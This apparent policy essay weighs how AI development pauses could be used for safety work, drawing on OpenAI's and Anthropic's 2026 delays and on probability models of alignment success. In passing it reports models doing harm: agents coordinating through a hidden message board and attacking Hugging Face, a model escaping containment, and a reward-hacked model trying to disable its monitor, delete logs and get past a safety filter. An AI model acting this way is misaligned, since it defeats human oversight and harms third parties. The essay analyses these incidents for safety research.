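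Other proponents want time for more than work on the models themselves. The employees who signed the July letter wanted time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", in a sentence quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Altman said on a podcast that society may need time to "harden" around new levels of capability, Axios reported. Amodei also wants more time for public debate about how society uses AI.

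These uses need different things, and a delay by itself supplies only calendar time. The entries below are rough judgements:

| Use | Calendar time | People | Computing power | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing monitoring, test environments and training data | little | a lot | little | a lot |
| Training models to behave | some | some | a lot | a lot |
| Interpretability | some | a lot | some | a lot |
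| Building new tests | some | a lot | some | a lot |
| Protecting model weights from theft | a lot | a lot | little | little |
| Outside oversight | a lot | a lot | little | a lot |
| Hardening society | a lot | a lot | some | some |
| Public debate | a lot | some | little | little |

Operational work takes little compute and may be the most urgent. According to thezvi, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI noticed only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Finding the board earlier would probably have taken hardly any compute, just a few people with access to the training systems and time to look.

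Faults in training tasks can also seriously damage a model's behavior. In an experiment Anthropic published on 1 September, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. They then gave it a mathematical proof too hard to complete honestly, with a monitor watching for a particular cheat. Brittney Ball recounts that the model tried to shut down the monitor and delete the log, and when a safety filter blocked those commands, it looked for ways around the filter. It did this in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the model before this training.

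Someone therefore has to check training tasks for loopholes before a model learns from them. Suppose a company adds 1,000 tasks a month and its staff can check 600. The backlog grows by 400 a month. If the company slows down and adds only 500, the staff can check them all and start on the backlog. Better checking agents would have the same effect, provided they don't miss the loopholes the model finds.

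Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks operational excellence and moderate caution won't make superintelligence safe. If he is right, a few months of repairs could prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face and still leave most of the risk from superintelligence in place.

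Outside oversight depends more on calendar time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a company finishes a new frontier model every eight weeks, an eleven-week assessment is out of date before it appears. With sixteen weeks between models, the company would have five weeks to act on the findings. A larger team could work faster, and evaluators who stay inside a company don't have to start from nothing each time. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

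### Moving people and chips

Most of the work listed in the table requires many people, and experienced safety researchers are scarce. A company could transfer staff from capability research, but they would need time to learn.

Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers. If nobody changes jobs, they do 150 person-months of work in a three-month pause. If 100 capability researchers join them and are half as productive at first, the newcomers add another 150. But if the original 50 spend a fifth of their time training them, they do 30 fewer person-months of research, so the total is 270, or 80% more than without the transfer. The newcomers might be fully productive within days at checking training tasks, which resembles their old work. They would probably take longer to learn to judge whether a model is hiding something, which coding agents can't yet take over. A company would gain a lot in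 a short pause by choosing and training these people beforehand.

Chips are easier to reassign, but only teams with experiments ready can use them.

Calling for a slowdown doesn't by itself move resources to safety research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeals with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as the year before. The contrast is a little unfair as a charge of hypocrisy, since much of the acceleration came before his September essay. Still, any extra time for safety research will have to come from decisions the company hadn't yet made by then.

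### Telling safety research from capability research

A rule that reserves staff or chips for safety research has to define safety research, and a lot of work improves both safety and capability. A researcher who gets a model to report that it failed to fix a bug has made it both more honest and a better coding agent. Removing loopholes from training tasks keeps the model from learning to cheat and forces it to learn the task. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples, they were improving a product. A company that wanted to keep up its capability research could call much of it safety research without lying outright.

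The AI Futures Project would avoid the dispute by making companies publish everything they do with the computing power set aside for safety. This suits alignment and interpretability research better than operational work. Publishing exactly how a company's monitoring works, or how an agent got out of a test environment, could help attackers and perhaps future agents. Tests may also lose their value once they appear in later models' training data. Auditors could review such work in confidence, but they would still have to judge what counts as safety research.

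Brittney Ball makes the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's plan "pacing without publishing" because the four areas he names would produce knowledge that stays inside the company. This general charge is too strong, since Anthropic published the cheating experiment, which is Ball's main example. Ball's narrower criticism is harder to answer. Anthropic's security documentation for users of its coding agent covers attacks from outside, but according to Ball, users don't learn from it that a model might itself try to get around the filter. Ball concedes that the researchers deliberately broke the model and that the experiment doesn't show that released versions of Claude behave this way. Even so, research done during a delay protects users only if it reaches the people who write the instructions and configure the products.

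### Shifting resources after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, includes the transfer of resources in its definition of pacing. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff away from that research. The company could use them to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make further automation safer, either by improving the models or by helping society withstand what they can do.

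IFP argues that this doesn't have to slow innovation overall, and that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. People who don't expect AI progress to speed up dramatically would give up little by agreeing to a threshold in advance. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule.

For safety research, however, a lot depends on which of the two uses the company picks. On Gan's assumptions, chips that go to safety research help it over four times as much as chips that go to customers. But customers pay, so without a further rule or subsidy, most companies would presumably choose them. IFP lists the best allocation of the resources, and whether the government should try to influence it, among the questions that policymakers still have to answer. It also leaves the thresholds to later analysis.

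### OpenAI's interruptions

OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

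OpenAI paused only part of its training, according to the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, identifies that part as reinforcement learning for frontier models, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pausing this stage was sensible because a model can learn to exploit loopholes during it. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, because its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

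It is unclear how long the August pause lasted. On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Some training was therefore under way less than five weeks after the August announcement, though that training may never have stopped.

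OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed how many people and chips it moved, or published measurements of how its models changed as a result. The September escape shows that the overhaul had not closed every gap by then. But OpenAI had missed the message board for months, and after the escape it paused training before the end of September. Its monitoring may have improved, or the second failure may have been easier to notice.

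OpenAI also held back finished models. In early September it delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new model.

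This is the clearest case in 2026 of safety tests changing a company's decision, but it is much weaker evidence that the extra weeks made a model safer. GPT-6.2 might be a repaired GPT-6.1 or a largely separate model, and outsiders would need both models' results on the same alignment tests to see what had improved. Withholding a release also doesn't necessarily slow frontier development, because a company can keep using the model for its own research.

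### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, though no incident forced it to. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote that the company had had no security breach or credible concern about one. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would postpone the run beyond January if needed.

The six-week delay gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks to prepare before there are new weights to steal. Lifland's estimate that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days is a poor measure of that benefit. It also makes sense to do some alignment work before pretraining. A company can repeat the later stages of training fairly cheaply, but if it finds a serious fault in the pretraining data afterwards, it may have to accept the fault or pay to repeat much of the run.

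Anthropic has not disclosed what the time has produced so far, and no one can measure a change in a model that the company hasn't begun to train. It could still test the alignment work by training two small models, one with the data and methods it had ready in November and one with those from January, and giving both to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors found no difference, the six weeks probably did little for alignment, at least in models of that size. To test the security work, it could hire a team to try to steal a decoy file under the old protections and then under the new ones.

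### Why these cases prove so little

None of these delays can be compared with a similar company or model that went ahead on schedule. If GPT-6.2 deceives people less often than GPT-6.1 did, the extra weeks might be the reason. OpenAI might also have made the same improvement without a delay, or the newer model might be better at recognising tests.

The timing of OpenAI's pauses also makes their effect hard to judge. A company usually pauses after something has gone unusually badly, so the following months would probably look better even if nobody did anything useful. But incidents can also get worse while a company's safeguards improve, because each new model is better at finding gaps in them.

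Some sceptics argue that if a leading company had stopped improving its models six months ago, nobody would be any safer today. Its competitors would have carried on, they say, and the company would have lost some of the income, staff and political influence it could use to push for common rules.

That is plausible for a company that stops and does little else. But if OpenAI had stopped training in June and had people search its training systems, they might have found the message board before the agents attacked anyone. Without a search, the board would still have been there when training resumed. The value of a pause for research also depends on how the time is used. By Gan's formula, six months in which safety researchers also had the capability researchers' chips would have been worth about 13 normal months, although they would have lacked the better agents and newer models of the autumn.

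Sceptics also worry that if a company stopped over a general fear of losing control, and resumed three months later with little to show, the next warning might be less believable. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April, it could point to a specific danger, the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. A company could reduce the risk to its credibility if, before it stopped, it published a list of the problems it meant to solve, and then let its embedded evaluators report which of them it had solved.

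## Whether more research time would make advanced AI safer

Extra research lowers the risk from advanced AI only if it turns a failure into a success. In the worked example, researchers do 33 units of safety work before models become dangerous, and a three-month delay with the last stage's agents adds 18 more, or 55%. The delay changes the outcome only if aligning the first dangerous models takes between 33 and 51 units. If it takes 20, researchers succeed even without the delay, and if it takes 2,000, they fail even with it.

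Optimists who think alignment is nearly solved and pessimists who think it will take decades can agree that a few more months of research would change little. The extra time matters most to people who expect alignment research to narrowly succeed or narrowly fail.

### How much 55% more work raises the chance of success

Nobody knows how much work alignment needs. Suppose someone can say only that it takes between 3 and 3,000 units, and considers 3 to 30 units as likely as 30 to 300 or 300 to 3,000. If they also spread their guess evenly within each of these steps on a logarithmic scale, then

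chance that the work done is enough = ln(work done / 3) / ln(1,000).

The chance is 35% for 33 units and 41% for 51. The gain is ln(1.55) / ln(1,000), or about 6 percentage points, and the same proportional increase would add as much anywhere else in the range. Someone who has narrowed the answer down to between 10 and 100 units would divide by ln(10) instead and get a gain of 19 points, from 52% to 71%. The first gain is a third of the second because the wider range has three tenfold steps, and the delay helps only if the answer lies in the step that researchers have reached.

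For the range from 3 to 3,000 units, longer delays give these chances of success:

| Length of delay | With today's agents | With the last stage's agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| 3 months | 37% | 41% |
| 1 year | 41% | 51% |
| 2 years | 45% | 59% |
| 10 years | 62% | 80% |

Each additional month of research time helps less than the one before, because it is a smaller share of the total. Ten extra years is 40 times as long as three extra months but helps only about seven times as much.

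Most people who have thought about alignment have a best guess and don't consider every order of magnitude equally likely. The next table assumes a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with about a two-thirds chance that the true amount lies between a tenth of the best guess and ten times the best guess:

| Best guess of the work needed, compared with the work done without a delay | Chance of success without a delay | With 55% more work | Gain in points |
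|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |
| A tenth | 84.1% | 88.3% | 4.2 |
| The same | 50.0% | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Ten times | 15.9% | 20.9% | 5.0 |
| A hundred times | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.2 |

The delay still adds four or five points even if someone's guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They can conclude that it adds next to nothing only if they are confident as well as optimistic or pessimistic. If they were surer of their guess, with a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three, the gain in the middle row would double to more than 15 points, and the gains in the first and last rows would practically vanish.

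These gains also depend on whether people are guessing how much work is needed or how much progress. A guess about work already allows for diminishing returns. If the guess is about progress, and progress grows with the square root of work, the 6-point gain from the first calculation shrinks to about 3 points.

### From success to lower risk

Raising the chance of solving alignment lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a smaller amount, because companies might not use the solution and a misaligned model might cause only damage that people can reverse. If companies use the extra results 80% of the time, and failure leads to an irreversible catastrophe half the time, a 6-point increase in the chance of solving alignment lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.5 points. Mowshowitz adds that superintelligence could end badly even if researchers solve alignment, and extra alignment research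 wouldn't help with that.

By the standards of other industries, 2.5 points is a lot. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so even if advanced AI ended all deaths, a three-month delay would lead to at most about 15 million additional deaths, or 0.2% of the world's population. If failure would kill everyone, the delay would have to lower the chance of failure by only about 0.2 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. This estimate leaves out the illness and poverty that AI could relieve, and the chance that a less careful rival benefits from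 the delay. But it suggests that optimists would need to be very confident to conclude that the lost benefits outweigh the added safety.

### How much time people think alignment needs

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in 2023, was close to the optimistic end. An optimist today could point to the ten known failures that Anthropic's agents reduced in August. If people can also name and measure the failures of later models, agents will probably keep fixing them, and three more months would hardly affect the result.

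Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic could plausibly manage if alignment problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and mainly require operational excellence and caring about the outcome. If the problems are much harder than that, the prospects look "rather grim for everyone". He respects the arguments that alignment is close to hopeless if companies keep racing, but he isn't fully convinced and thinks it could also turn out to be "super doable".

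Amodei's position implies that the outcome will be fairly close. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to advance alignment. In the thousandfold range, a year or two with today's agents raises the chance of success by only 6 to 11 percentage points. In the range from 10 to 100 units, it would add 19 to 32 points. So either Amodei expects much better agents during the extra time, or he thinks the remaining work is about as large as what researchers will do anyway.

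Lifland and his colleagues don't think the field is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. They account for AI speeding up the research, though they call the companies' plans for this "nebulous". They also set a stricter goal than Amodei did in September, since they want the risk to be very small. In the thousandfold range, a 99% chance of success takes about 2,800 units, or another 38 years with the last stage's agents. Agents would have to be about 20 times as productive as those to cut the 38 years to two. Someone with that range could accept that a year helps a great deal and still agree with Lifland that only a very long slowdown makes AI safe enough.

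Researchers also disagree about how hard alignment is. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, finds it strange that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of doom above 90% when almost everyone else who has thought seriously about the question gives a lower figure. Herd writes that some optimists may not have faced the hardest arguments, but that long-standing researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano certainly have, and their estimates are also much lower. An outsider who can't tell who is right has good reason to use a wide range of estimates.

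### What the fall from 75% to 40% assumes

In the AI Futures Project's example, independent limits on risk lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Achieving the same reduction through extra research alone would take about 11 times as much work if the amount needed could fall anywhere in a thousandfold range, or 2.2 times as much if the range were tenfold.

But the group attributes only part of the improvement to research time. Companies under such limits would also have a reason to choose safer designs that cost more. For example, they might avoid training methods that teach a model to hide its reasoning, or agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. Without such measures, a slowdown of the same length would presumably achieve less.

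The example also shows how a longer transition can add risk. The group assumes three leading companies, each with an average risk of about 1% a month. This adds up to about 42% over the 18 months that full-speed development would take in the example, and would add up to 60% over 30 months. If slowing down means that companies run dangerous models for longer, total risk falls only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the period grows. At full speed, a 75% total over 18 months implies about 2.5% a month for each company. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each company would have to get below 0.6% a month.

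This problem doesn't arise if the delay comes before models are dangerous, because the monthly risk is then close to zero. It matters for plans to use a lead to delay at the last moment, when companies would be using models that may already be able to sabotage the work.

### Whether findings on today's models hold for stronger ones

All the calculations so far count research on today's models as progress towards aligning much more capable ones. If there is only an even chance that the findings carry over, a gain of 6 points becomes an expected gain of 3. Direct evidence that they carry over is limited. Anthropic's August experiment tested its methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, none of them near the frontier. Amodei has compared research on the models of 2023 to experiments on bacteria, which implies that findings can become nearly irrelevant within three years.

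Companies already assume that evidence from earlier models applies to newer ones when they judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for the models it had by 15 July. One supporting claim is that, given experience with earlier Anthropic models, the new ones are unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. The inference is reasonable from one model to a slightly better one trained in much the same way, but much weaker for a model several generations later.

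METR's researchers reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk.

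The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that embedded evaluators have since received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In November, after an assessment with far more access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research with the July models was low.

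Limited capability is the only protection certain to disappear as models improve. The July models' safety is therefore poor evidence that current alignment methods will work at the danger level, which weakens the optimists' case, but it isn't evidence that the methods will fail. Nobody can yet tell from outside which row of the bell-curve table is closest to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that research hasn't been keeping up. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the same document, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the report covering February to July. Safety researchers had better agents in those months than ever before, but Anthropic still judged that the risk had grown. A rating can also rise because a company learns about an old problem, as when Anthropic worsened its rating for chemical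 and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

A slower pace can make it safer to rely on earlier findings by letting researchers check them more often. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of holding for the next generation of models, independently each time. If companies release six generations and nobody rechecks the finding, the chance that it still holds is 53%. At 80% per generation, it is 26%. If researchers have time to retest the finding on every new model and repair what no longer works, they need to trust it for only one generation at a time. Carlsmith makes a similar case for restraint, arguing that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage's models are safe.

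For this purpose, three months spread across several generations of models are more useful than one three-month pause before the first. But some risk remains however slowly companies develop AI, because until the first model that could cause a catastrophe exists, nobody can safely test whether a finding holds for it.

### Whether to work on alignment or on slowing AI down

People who want to reduce AI risk also have to decide how to split their effort between slowing AI development and aligning AI. Seth Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this privately, revising their statements in response to each other until both were ready to publish *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* on 28 November. They convinced each other on many points.

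The pseudonymous cousin_it thinks activism to slow AI down gets too little support and would move some money towards it. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports two arguments for this view. AI companies move faster than society can respond, and cars became safer even though the campaigner Ralph Nader never worked on car technology. The comparison with cars works best where companies neglect safety technology that already exists. Carmakers knew how to fit seat belts, and AI companies know how to search their training systems for hidden message boards. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent model, so pressure on companies can only gain time for someone to find out.

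Herd thinks the answer depends on the project and that general arguments for either side don't settle it. The two writers link to a spreadsheet of simple mathematical models where readers can enter their own estimates to compare projects.

The calculation in this section can serve the same purpose. Suppose a campaign makes a three-month delay in the last stage 5 percentage points more likely. In the thousandfold range, this raises the chance of success by 5% of 6.3 points, or 0.3 points. A research project that adds 1% to all the useful safety work raises the chance by ln(1.01) / ln(1,000), or 0.14 points, so the campaign is the better choice. If the project adds 3%, it raises the chance by 0.43 points and is the better choice. The result can be reversed by small changes in guesses that nobody can check, which supports Herd's view that the details of a project matter more than its category.

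An older post, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, compares funding alignment with slowing AI down more broadly. In its model, doubling the time before superintelligence helps alignment more than doubling alignment funding, partly because an extra researcher adds less than an extra year for everyone. But when the post appeared, safety research received only $100 million to $200 million a year, while four big technology companies spent $235 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI. Doubling safety funding should be much easier than halving the speed of an industry over a thousand times larger. These figures are out of date, though safety research is still far smaller than the industry.

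Herd's top priority is finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, and Herd currently considers most guesses about this to be vibes. If the campaign only gains time for the same kind of research, the answer wouldn't much change how the campaign compares with the research project, because both lose value if the findings don't carry over to superhuman systems. But the answer would matter a lot for choosing between a few months' delay and a much longer halt. If today's results predicted almost nothing, a short delay now would be nearly worthless for research, and the time would be better spent negotiating a lasting agreement.

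Herd and cousin_it conclude that people should urgently do both and improve the models for choosing between them. Carlsmith also supports a major effort to restrain AI development, but he disagrees with people who would nearly abandon technical safety research for it. He thinks it is well worth trying to make automated alignment researchers safe, even if alignment is difficult.

### Alignment work that hides warning signs

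More alignment research could even increase the risk. According to an objection discussed in the exchange, some of it makes models look better without making them much safer. People then see fewer failures and become less afraid, and companies become less careful.

Visible failures seem to change what companies do. Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons he began calling for a slower pace. If better training had prevented that attack but left the same tendencies in a more capable successor, the first visible failure might have come later and done more damage.

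Whether such training helps depends on how much of the underlying problem it fixes. Suppose models carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, but there is an 80% chance that they first misbehave in a way that alarms people into slowing down, which halves the risk. The overall risk is then 24%. Now suppose new training makes models behave better, which reduces the chance of a warning to 30%. If the training also lowers the underlying risk to 30%, the overall risk still rises slightly, to 25.5%. If it lowers the underlying risk to 25%, the overall risk falls to about 21%.

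It would be a mistake to hold back alignment research so that warning shots can happen. The reply in the exchange compares doing this, and then doing the research at the last minute, to "playing chicken with the headlights out". The first serious failure might be irreversible, or people might explain it away, and a scheming model would try not to give a warning. Researchers who began only after a disaster would have to do in weeks what the worked example spreads over a year.

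The objection is still a good reason to choose carefully how to use extra months. Better tests, monitoring and interpretability make a warning more likely, while training that removes a behaviour makes one less likely. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, misbehaviour appeared, which provided such a warning without harming users. A company can fix a failure and still let others learn from it if it keeps a copy of each model from before alignment training and publishes how that copy behaves.

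Employees can also give warnings by quitting publicly. Barlark reports a suggestion from the exchange that, ideally, fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment researchers would do this, along with a larger share of the people working on capabilities. If all the worried employees left, only optimists would remain to decide whether the next model was safe.

Companies can also hide warning signs by leaving them out of public reports. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its August report that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have warned outsiders too by publishing these examples, unless the details would have helped someone get around the monitoring.
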